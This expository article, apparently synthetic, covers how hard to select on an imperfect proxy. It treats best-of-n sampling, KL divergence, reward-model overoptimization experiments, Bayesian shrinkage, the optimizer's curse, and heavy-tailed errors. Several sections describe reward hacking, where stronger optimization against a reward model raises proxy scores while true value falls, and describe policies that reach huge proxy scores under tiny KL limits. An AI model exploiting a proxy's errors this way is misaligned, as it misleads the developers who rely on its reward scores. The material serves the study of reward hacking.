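# How hard to select on an imperfect proxy: shrinkage, error tails, early stopping and caps on best-of-n

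## Proxies, selection strength and the point where more selection does harm

A proxy is a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. An employer ranks applicants by interview score because nobody can observe in advance how well each would do the job. A company may rank a language model's draft answers using a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In both cases, the score only partly agrees with what the chooser wants.

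Selecting on a proxy usually helps at first. If the measure carries any useful information, a candidate from the top tenth will tend to be better than one picked at random. But at the very top of the ranking, a candidate may rank there because of a large error in its score. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, warns that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage is too blunt to act on because it doesn't specify how strong selection must be before the measure fails. Anyone selecting on a proxy needs that number, or at least a procedure for approximating it.

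Let V be the true value of an option to the chooser, and let S be its proxy score. The error X is the difference between them, so S = V + X. This equation assumes nothing about the error, since it only defines X. The chooser's assumptions are in the noise model, which is the distribution they assign to X, including any dependence of X on V. The chooser sees S but usually never sees V. A high score can come from a high V, a high X or some of each, and the effect of stronger selection depends on how that mixture changes further up the ranking.

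### Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to select on a proxy is best-of-n. The chooser draws n candidates independently from a reference model (the source of candidates before any selection), scores each one, and keeps the highest scorer. A larger n means harder selection. Best-of-n competes with far more elaborate methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports results for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, and even the best of four gave a significant boost.

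*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a gentler variant, soft best-of-n. The chooser again draws and scores n candidates, but then picks one at random, giving candidate i a probability proportional to exp(S_i/λ), where λ is a temperature. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 4, the top one is picked about 84% of the time at λ = 1 and about 53% at λ = 3. As λ falls towards zero, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a blind draw from the reference model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write the same rule with λ multiplying the score in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, so a large λ there means hard selection.

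Reweighting every possible output by exp(S/λ) gains the most expected score for a given distance from the reference model. Soft best-of-n approaches this optimal reweighting as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

"Distance" here means KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. A simple case gives the feel of it. If the chooser accepts only candidates from a subset that makes up a share p of the reference model's output, the divergence is −log p. Accepting only the top 64th therefore costs log 64, about 4.2 nats. Best-of-64 is a little weaker than that, because the best of 64 draws lands in the top 64th less than two times in three. The formula for best-of-n is

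KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and about 5.9 at n = 1,024. Multiplying the number of candidates by sixteen has added less than three nats. Best-of-n is an expensive way to select very hard: reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as an identity, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among n draws, which is true for long free-form answers but not for short ones such as yes or no.

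### A running example

Suppose that V is standard normal among candidates from the reference model. For 99% of candidates, the error X is also standard normal and independent of V. For the other 1%, the error is still independent of V and centred on zero, but its standard deviation is 10. The chooser cannot tell which candidates belong to the 1%. All figures for this example are approximate and come from direct calculation, not a published source.

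Three averages are easy to confuse here, and arguments about proxies often slide from one to another:

- the expected true value *at* a given score, which is the average V of candidates that score exactly s;
- the expected true value *above* a given score, which is what a chooser gets by accepting everyone over a bar;
- the expected true value *under best-of-n*, which is the average V of the winner.

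About one candidate in 64 scores 3.2 or more. Candidates who score exactly 3.2 have an average true value of about 1.57, compared with about 1.42 for all those who score 3.2 or more and about 1.33 for the winner of a best-of-64. The gap is wider at a score of 4, where candidates who score exactly 4 average about 1.87 and those who score 4 or more average about 0.95. Candidates from the badly measured 1% make up only about 7% of those who score exactly 4 but about 60% of those who score 4 or more, because hardly any ordinary candidates score much above 4.

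The average true value under best-of-n can be calculated from the average true value at each score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the density of the winner as the reference model's density at that output multiplied by n·Q^(n−1), where Q is the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher. Best-of-n therefore averages the true value over every rank in the distribution. Higher ranks get more of the weight as n increases, but lower ranks always keep some, which is why the averages can peak in different places. In the example, true value at a given score is greatest near a score of 4.3, while the best bar to set is near 2.9, which admits a little over 2% of candidates, and the best n is about 50. Getting from one of these peaks to another requires a calculation.

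### Disappointment and reversal

Without the badly measured 1% in the example, value and error are both standard normal for everyone, so a candidate's expected true value is exactly half its score, however high the score. The best of 64 scores about 3.3 and is worth about 1.7, while the best of 1,024 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Someone who took the scores at face value would overestimate both candidates, the second by more. But the second is still better in expectation, and ignoring the effort of drawing more candidates, a larger n would always raise the expected true value of the one selected.

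Disappointment is the winner's tendency to score above its true value. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Almost any noisy measure produces it, and it is a reason to discount the winner's score but not in itself a reason to select less. Reversal is a range of selection strengths in which harder selection raises the proxy score but lowers the expected true value. It begins at the turning point where expected true value peaks, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. Past that point, a chooser does better by selecting less hard, even if candidates are free.

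Putting the 1% back produces a reversal.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Chance that the winner is one of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1.8 | about 2.9 | about 1.17 | about 6% |
| 32 | about 2.5 | about 3.8 | about 1.31 | about 12% |
| 64 | about 3.2 | about 4.9 | about 1.33 | about 21% |
| 128 | about 3.9 | about 6.4 | about 1.20 | about 37% |
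| 256 | about 4.5 | about 8.7 | about 0.89 | about 59% |
| 1,024 | about 5.9 | about 15 | about 0.24 | about 96% |

The score rises all the way down the table, so the score column alone doesn't reveal the problem. The last column shows why true value falls. An ordinary candidate scores above 6 about once in 90,000 draws, while more than a quarter of badly measured candidates do. With 16 draws, the pool usually contains no badly measured candidates, so the winner is an ordinary candidate whose score is informative about true value. With 256 draws, the pool contains two or three badly measured candidates, and if one of them has a large positive error, it wins. Its true value is then close to that of a candidate picked at random, because each extra point of score raises its expected true value by only about a hundredth of a point.

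As n grows, an ordinary winner gets better, but the winner is less likely to be ordinary. These two effects balance at about 50 candidates. Between 64 and 128 candidates, an ordinary winner improves from about 1.66 to about 1.83, but the chance that the winner is ordinary drops from about 79% to about 63%, and the loss outweighs the gain. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at 32 or 64 loses very little. Going to 1,024 loses more than four fifths of what selection had gained.

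Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that, for best-of-n and a bounded true value, the curve changes direction at most once. It could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem seems to need some further condition, because the curve in the running example turns twice, and cutting V off at some large bound would not remove the second turn. That turn comes past about 2,000 candidates, where the curve starts to creep upwards because even a very unreliable score carries a trace of information. This recovery is of no practical use, since getting back to 1.33 would take a winning score of about 134, more than thirteen standard deviations from the mean even for the badly measured group.

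### The experiment that measured the rise and fall

A reversal is hard to observe in real use because detecting it requires measuring V, and people use a proxy because V is hard to measure. Having people judge enough answers at every selection strength is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough gauge of a model's size) and treated its score as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

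The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This happened under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's score to retrain the model that writes the answers. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also fitted simple curves to the best-of-n results up to n = 1,000 and then tested them up to n = 60,000, so they predicted the shape at high selection strength before seeing the data in that range.

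Gao and colleagues inferred from the fall in the gold score that the proxy's error was not simply independent normal noise, which matters for every method of choosing a selection strength. If true value and error are independent and both normal, expected true value rises in a straight line with the score, as in the example without its 1%. Such noise can make the gain smaller than the score suggests, but it cannot make expected true value fall as selection gets stronger. So either the noise had some other distribution or something besides independent noise was at work, and Gao and colleagues favoured the second explanation. A proxy learns from ordinary answers, but strong selection picks unusual ones. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

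In the terms used here, that error depends on the candidate and grows in the region that selection favors. The error in the running example is independent of true value but very large for a few candidates. With either error, true value rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues built another version by hand, using a proxy that matched the true reward except among its own top-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores went with lower true reward. Disagreement over the top 5% was enough to make best-of-n overshoot. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to identify the kind of error that caused it.

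The experiment has limits, most of which Gao and colleagues pointed out. It measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and gold model also came from the same family, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a human judge. KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did, both before and after the peak. A turning point measured in nats therefore applies only to the method that produced it.

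The models were of the GPT-3 generation, and the particular numbers are now out of date, but the design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated it in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*).

### What the chooser has to know

The running example is easy to solve on paper because its noise model is given, but someone facing real candidates would not have that model. Suppose they paid for a gold measurement, an expensive but more trusted reading of true value, on 100 candidates drawn at random. There is more than a one in three chance that none of the 100 would belong to the badly measured 1%. The data would then look like the harmless case in which value and error are both normal, and they could wrongly conclude that more selection never does harm.

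Methods for choosing a selection strength differ in what they require us to know about the proxy's error. Correcting each score for its unreliability requires a noise model for the whole range of scores. A rule based on the tail of the error needs only the rate at which extreme errors become rare, but the tail has the fewest observations. Stopping when a held-out gold measure peaks requires no noise model, but it does require trusting the gold measure. Fixing a cap on n in advance requires even less, though there must be some basis for choosing the cap. Marking down unreliable candidates requires some sign of which ones are unreliable.

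## The case for correcting scores by Bayesian shrinkage

A chooser who has a model of the error in the scores can use it to work out each option's posterior mean (its expected true value given its score) and pick the option with the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, argued for this approach in decision analysis, a field that helps organisations choose between projects by estimating what each is worth. On this view, selecting hard is fine as long as the chooser selects on the posterior mean.

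### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler describe a consulting study that costs perhaps $50,000 and estimates the value of several options. Finding the true values, with unlimited time and computing power, might cost millions. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if consultants repeated the study many times, their estimates for an option would average out to its true value. The client picks the option with the highest estimate.

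The client should still expect disappointment. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With four options it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any distribution of unbiased errors, the highest score is on average at least as high as the true value of the option that received it. Let W be the option with the highest score and B the option with the highest true value. W scores at least as high as B and is worth no more, so W's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because B is defined by its true value, not its score. W's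 error must therefore average zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because the best one then tends to get the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures, which had made the curse fade too quickly as the differences grew. If three true values lie one error standard deviation apart, the client picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. Errors that all the options share do less damage. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same inflated estimate of the oil in the ground, that estimate raises all the scores together and gives no plan an advantage.

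### The posterior mean

A score is unbiased if, for any given true value, the average score equals that value. But a chooser knows the score and has to estimate the true value. The average true value for a given score also depends on how common different true values were to begin with, which the prior describes.

The normal case shows how the two combine. Let true values have prior mean m and variance t², and let the error be independent of true value, with mean zero and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value v given the score is proportional to

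exp[−(v − m)²/(2t²) − (score − v)²/(2s²)].

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the posterior distribution is normal and its mean lies where the exponent is greatest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − m)/t² = (score − v)/s², and solving for v gives

posterior mean = m + [t²/(t² + s²)](score − m).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. If the scores contain no error, the fraction is 1 and they need no correction. If they are mostly error, the fraction is close to zero and every candidate's estimate ends up near the prior mean. In the running example without its badly measured 1%, both variances are 1, so the fraction is one half. If the proxy also overrates everything by a fixed amount, the chooser subtracts that amount from the score before shrinking it, as Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) do in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*.

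Choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment completely, provided the prior and the noise model are right. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming that anything is normal. Each option's posterior mean is its expected true value given all the scores, and picking the largest does not change that. A reader of the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. That would be true if the new estimates were unbiased only given the true value, but they are already conditioned on the scores, which are all the chooser uses to select.

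### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every candidate has the same prior and the same normal error variance, the formula multiplies every score's distance from m by the same fraction. Shrinkage then corrects the chooser's estimate of the winner's value without changing which candidate wins. The correction can still matter when the chooser must compare the winner with an option outside the pool. In the harmless version of the example, someone who already holds an option known to be worth 2 should keep it, but would switch to the best of 64 candidates if they took that candidate's score at face value.

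Shrinkage can change the ranking of candidates when their error variances differ. With a standard normal prior, a candidate who scores 4 on a measure with error variance 9 has a posterior mean of 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. Another who scores 3 on a measure with error variance 1 has a posterior mean of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the lower scorer is the better choice. The chooser needs an error variance for each candidate, which might come from repeated measurements or from disagreement among several proxies.

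Removing a proxy's average bias is no substitute for shrinkage. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten options that vary widely in true value (standard deviation 4) and have accurate estimates (error standard deviation 1) that run two points too high. Ten more options vary little (standard deviation 1) and have nearly unbiased but very noisy estimates (error standard deviation 10). Subtracting the average bias from each estimate lowers the expected true value of the chosen option by about 0.40, because it takes two points from the accurate group and so makes a noisy option more likely to be chosen. Under the shrinkage formula, an accurate option that scores 5 has an expected true value of about 2.8, while a noisy option that scores 15 has an expected true value of about 0.15.

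### When a higher score is a worse sign

So far the chooser has known which candidates have unreliable scores, but often the only sign of unreliability is the score itself. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that extreme performance can be relatively weak evidence of ability, so the highest performers need not have the highest expected ability. Suppose a few fund managers take enormous risks and the rest do not. A moderately good year suggests skill, but a spectacular year mostly suggests that the manager is one of the risk-takers. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, found a related effect in repeated selection, even though skill was unrelated to risk-taking in their model. Performance in each period was skill plus noise, and the survivors' average skill could rise at first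 and later fall.

Whether the posterior mean can fall as the score rises depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that the error is independent of true value and that the logarithm of its density is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Normal, logistic and uniform errors all meet this condition. Take two scores, a and a higher one b. The ratio

(probability density of score b given v)/(probability density of score a given v)

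then never decreases as v increases. Moving from a to b therefore shifts belief towards higher true values, whatever the prior, and the posterior mean cannot fall. If the log density is not concave, there is at least one prior for which the posterior mean does fall somewhere.

An error distribution with a heavy tail breaks the condition, because its log density drops steeply near the centre and flattens further away. Dawid showed in 1973 that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the prior's, the posterior returns almost to the prior when the observation is large enough. O'Hagan later studied this effect as outlier rejection. A Bayesian who allows for gross errors will discount an absurd reading without a separate rule for rejecting it.

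The error in the running example is a mixture of two normal distributions, which also breaks the condition. The posterior mean is half the score for an ordinary candidate and the score divided by 101 for a badly measured one. A chooser who cannot tell which type a candidate is averages the two means, weighting each by the probability of that type given the score.

| Score | Chance that the candidate is one of the 1% | Posterior mean of true value |
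|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1% | about 1.48 |
| 4 | about 7% | about 1.87 |
| 4.3 | about 12% | about 1.90 |
| 5 | about 39% | about 1.53 |
| 6 | about 91% | about 0.34 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | about 0.08 |

Between 3 and 4.3, a higher score is still mostly evidence of value. By 6, the score is much more likely to come from one wild error than from an ordinary candidate that is both exceptionally good and exceptionally lucky. The best candidate in a pool is therefore roughly the one whose score is nearest 4.3. This rule is approximate because the curve falls faster above the peak than it rises below it, so a score of 5.3 predicts only about as much value as a score of 2.3. The curve slowly recovers at extreme scores, but this makes no practical difference because only a score of about 190 would match the peak.

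### More candidates do no harm

If the noise model is right, each candidate's posterior mean is a correct expectation of its true value. A chooser who draws one more candidate switches to it only if its posterior mean is higher than the current pick's, so the expected true value of the pick cannot fall as the pool grows. The reversal therefore disappears, and a cap on n is needed only to limit the work of drawing and scoring candidates.

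The following figures are for the running example, with the earlier results of picking the highest raw score beside them.

| Candidates (n) | Average true value, choosing by raw score | Average true value, choosing by posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1.17 | about 1.23 |
| 64 | about 1.33 | about 1.58 |
| 256 | about 0.89 | about 1.80 |
| 1,024 | about 0.24 | about 1.89 |

The strongest argument for shrinkage is the difference between the two columns at 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n with raw scores has lost most of its gains by then, while best-of-n with shrunken scores is close to its ceiling of about 1.90, even though both rules move equally far from the reference model in KL divergence at any given n. The turning point near n = 50 came from ranking candidates by their uncorrected scores, and stopping there gives up value that was available from the same scores after shrinkage.

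A chooser should still stop drawing candidates once the expected improvement from another one is worth less than the resources needed to draw it. That may happen well before 256 candidates, and going from 256 to 1,024 adds only about 0.09 to the expected true value.

The correction can be simple. In this example, most of the benefit comes from refusing candidates that score much above 5. But setting that cutoff requires knowing that scores become unreliable above 5, which may not be clear from the candidates' scores.

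### Estimating the prior from past cases

Many choosers face the same kind of decision over and over. Empirical Bayes methods use the accumulated cases to estimate the prior, so that nobody has to supply it from intuition. Tweedie's formula, which Efron discussed in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), goes further and skips the prior altogether. If the error is normal with known variance s², then

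posterior mean = score + s² × (slope of log f at that score),

where f is the density of scores across all cases. The formula follows from differentiating f. Each true value v contributes a normal curve centred on v, and the slope of that curve at a given score is its height times (v − score)/s². Averaging over the true values that could have produced the score gives (posterior mean − score)/s² for the slope of log f. Where high scores are becoming rare quickly, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. With enough past scores, a chooser can estimate f directly without ever observing a true value.

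However, the correction depends heavily on the assumption about the error. If someone applied Tweedie's formula to a huge sample of scores from the running example, believing that every error was normal with variance 1, they would correct a score of 6 to about 5.66, when the right answer is about 0.34. The two numbers add up to 6 because the scores would have exactly the same distribution if true value had the occasional extreme values and error were always standard normal. Scores alone therefore cannot show which of the two has the heavy tail, and the formula assigns it to whichever one the user has not assumed to be normal.

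In some fields the true values have fat tails and the errors do not. Companies often test changes to their websites with A/B tests, which show the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo and co-authors, 2020) studied such tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that the true effects had fat tails, with most ideas doing very little and a few doing a great deal. The errors, which are averages over very many users, were close to normal. An extreme result is then more likely to reflect a rare large success than sampling error, so it should be shrunk *less* than a middling one. Under the same Bayesian rule, an experimenter here would believe a score of 6 that a chooser in the running example would distrust.

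Researchers at Meta built a correction on this principle. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, model each experiment's measured effect as its true effect plus normal error with a known variance s². The true effect has a normal prior with mean zero and variance λτ. The factor τ is common to all the experiments, and the method estimates it from past ones. The factor λ is specific to each experiment and grows with the size of the measured effect:

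λ = (measured effect² + τ)/(4τ).

The posterior mean is then the measured effect times λτ/(λτ + s²). If τ and s² both equal 1, ordinary "global" shrinkage, which fixes λ at 1, halves every result, so 1 becomes 0.5 and 10 becomes 5. With the same values, the hybrid method turns 1 into about 0.33 and 10 into about 9.6. It shrinks small results more than global shrinkage does, but the amount it subtracts goes to zero as the measured effect grows. In the running example, it would turn a score of 6 into about 5.4, which would be a serious error.

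The method did well on Meta's own data. Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that the company had run a second time on new samples, and compared each corrected estimate with the repeat result. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected results, 1.121 for global shrinkage (about 12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (about 21% lower). Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeats, which no correction could remove. A shorter version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), also checked the 90% intervals around each estimate. They contained the reference value 91% or 92% of the time under all three methods, so the corrections improved the estimates but not the coverage of the intervals.

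The simulations in the 2026 paper show what the extra factor is for. Global shrinkage removed the selection bias when the assumed prior matched the simulated effects, and no other method beat it. But it did worse than no correction when the simulated effects had very heavy tails, because it pulled real successes too far towards zero. The hybrid method beat the uncorrected results at every tail weight Mudd and colleagues tried. They did not simulate heavy-tailed errors, the case that matters most for a proxy with occasional very large errors.

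Their paper also explains when the posterior mean needs a further adjustment for selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, the posterior mean for each launched change is already correct. If it tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that pass, it must explicitly model that filter when computing the posterior. Ordinary best-of-n resembles the first case, since every candidate is different and gets one score. Scoring the same answer repeatedly and reporting its best score would be an example of the second.

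Past cases are also incomplete because people usually learn the true value only of what they chose. In a set of 100 decisions simulated by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, a standard regression on the chosen options alone put the average true value of all options at about 4.0, when it was 3.0, and underestimated how much true values varied. It also attributed all of the disappointment to the estimators' general optimism, which accounted for only 44% of it. A method that treated the unchosen options' true values as missing data, and repeatedly filled them in from the fitted model, came close to the right answers.

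Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then applied the missing-data approach to 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department had awarded, mostly to the lowest bidder. The projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. They attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection and about 24% to systematic underbidding, with the rest unexplained. The ranges are wide: 49% to 82% for selection and 0 to 45% for systematic underbidding. The split also relies on 131 projects that attracted a single bid, so selection could not have affected them, and it assumes that bidding errors were similar on the other projects, though a contractor who faces no competition may well bid differently. Still, the method shows that a chooser can recover a prior and an error variance from incomplete records, and that fitting them to the winners alone gives wrong estimates.

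### The objection that the prior is invented

A company with thousands of past experiments can use them to estimate a prior, but a philanthropist comparing a vaccination programme with a project to prevent an unprecedented kind of disaster has no comparable record for the second. Critics writing about charitable giving have argued that the Bayesian correction is unrealistic in such cases, and call it a "wrong-way reduction", a method that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. Besides estimating the project's value, which is already difficult, the philanthropist must state how the values of all such projects are distributed and how far the estimate is likely to be off. If those figures are guesses, the posterior mean is also a guess, and its precision is misleading. Ben-Haim makes the same objection in one line of his notes, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come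 from.

Ben-Haim's alternative uses no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose score could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error before the option's true value fell below that minimum. In the earlier example, the first option has a score of 4 with an error standard deviation of 3, and the second has a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1. If the minimum is 1, the first score could be too high by one standard deviation and the second by two, so the second option wins, as it did under shrinkage. If the minimum is above 2.5, the first option wins. The chooser still needs a scale for each option's error, and must choose a minimum instead of a prior.

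Defenders of shrinkage reply that taking scores at face value also implicitly assumes a prior. As the prior variance t² grows without limit, the fraction t²/(t² + s²) goes to 1 and the posterior mean becomes the raw score. Using raw scores therefore gives the same answers as assuming that true values are spread over an unlimited range. Hardly anyone believes that about charities or job applicants, and a rough prior based on general knowledge is likely to be closer to the truth.

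Even a quite rough prior can settle the choice. For the pair above, with a prior mean of zero, the option that scores 3 has the higher posterior mean whenever t² is below 23, so the chooser only has to be confident that true values have a standard deviation of less than about 4.8. With t² fixed at 1, the answer holds for any prior mean below 2.75. Trying a range of reasonable priors shows whether the decision depends on which prior the chooser picks. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model, which puts a distribution on the prior's mean and spread and uses the current scores to help estimate them. This method needs a reasonable number of comparable options, which a philanthropist with two unlike projects does not have.

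When reasonable priors imply different best options, Bayesian shrinkage can't determine which to choose. It prevents disappointment on average when the chooser's prior matches the population of cases, but two different priors cannot both match it. Shrinking harder to be safe discards real information and favours familiar options over better ones.

For someone selecting on a proxy, the prior is often easier to estimate than the noise model. They can draw candidates at random from the reference model and take gold measurements of them. If those measurements are accurate, 100 of them would estimate the mean true value in the running example to within about 0.2 and its standard deviation to within about 0.15. The same sample could easily contain none of the badly measured 1%. The objection that the numbers are invented therefore applies more to the noise model than to the prior, and most of all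 to the noise model's assumptions about rare, very large errors.

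## The case for letting the tail of the error decide

Rare, very large errors are the hardest part of a noise model to estimate, but they may be the only part a chooser needs to know to decide how hard to select. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens to true value as selection grows without limit. If the error is independent of true value, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A chooser can select as hard as they like when the error is light-tailed, but should hold back when it is heavy-tailed, because very strong selection then does no better than picking at random.

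This rule requires much less than Bayesian shrinkage does. It also gives proxy designers a goal, since a measure with frequent modest errors is safer to select on than one that is nearly always right but occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

### Why a heavy tail hides true value

Suppose a chooser accepts every candidate who scores above a bar t. A candidate with true value v clears the bar if its error exceeds t − v, so a good candidate's only advantage is that it needs a smaller error. With the bar at 10, a candidate worth 3 needs an error above 7, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error above 10. If errors are standard normal, an error above 7 is about 170 billion times as likely as one above 10. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³, it is only about three times as likely. Raising the bar to 100 greatly increases the better candidate's advantage under normal errors but shrinks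 it to about 10% under the heavy-tailed ones. With heavy-tailed errors, nearly everyone above the higher bar got there through a huge error, which a poor candidate is almost as likely to have as a good one.

Kwa and colleagues turn this into two theorems, both of which assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The heavy-tail theorem requires the error to be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify. True value must also have a lighter tail than the error by a clear margin: for some p > 1,

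t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

The expected true value above the bar then returns to the average of the reference model. The proof sorts the accepted candidates by true value. Those with unremarkable true values appear in nearly their original proportions, because the error's tail is so flat that small differences in true value barely change the chance of clearing the bar. Candidates good enough to clear the bar without a large error are too rare to affect the average. Candidates that combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error are also too rare, because a single huge error is more likely to produce the same score.

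In the light-tail theorem, expected true value grows without bound as the threshold t rises, provided that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero and V has no upper limit. For any level c, a candidate worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for a candidate worth more than c + 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one. Candidates worth less than c therefore become a smaller part of the accepted pool, and their share goes to zero however high c is.

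An exponential error is a borderline case. It counts as light-tailed, but each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, so a good candidate's advantage stops growing as the bar rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this case with true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the average error is 0.2, their formula gives an expected true value that rises from 0.5 to about 0.81 and then stays there however high the bar is set. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find the same three outcomes for any bounded true value: as the bar rises, the expected true value approaches the best available if errors are normal, levels off if they are exponential, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

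A heavy-tailed error does little harm if true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. Bing's website experiments, with their rare large successes, are closer to this case. The chooser therefore has to compare the tail of the error with the tail of true value.

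"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that selection gained nothing. When V and the error are independent, selection cannot lower the average of V, because for any fixed error it only removes cases where V is below some level.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty keeps the model close to the original, which is meant to limit how far it can exploit the proxy's errors. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that this protection can fail. If the proxy scores of the original model's outputs have a heavy tail, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy (a way of producing outputs) stays within the limit and has an average proxy score above the target.

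The proof works by making an extreme event less rare. Suppose the original model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A retrained model that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original. A model that instead produces scores above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, gains the same 15 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If scores were standard normal, a 15-point gain would require at least 112 nats. Raising an event's probability from q to p takes a divergence of about p log(p/q). If the event is a score above t, then as t grows, p can shrink in proportion to 1/t for the same gain. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero.

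If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The retrained model then has an enormous proxy score and almost no more true value than before. Unlike the theorems about a rising bar, this one doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. But it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty on divergence, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, because once the average score is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

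A bounded reward prevents the problem but can also cause harm. Clipping the profits used to reward a trading system, for example, would remove any incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits. Squashing the scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't help with best-of-n, because the candidates stay in the same order and the same one wins.

The KL theorem itself has little bearing on best-of-n at ordinary values of n, because best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% takes about 10 million candidates and a KL divergence of about 15 nats, a hundred times what the specially built policy needed.

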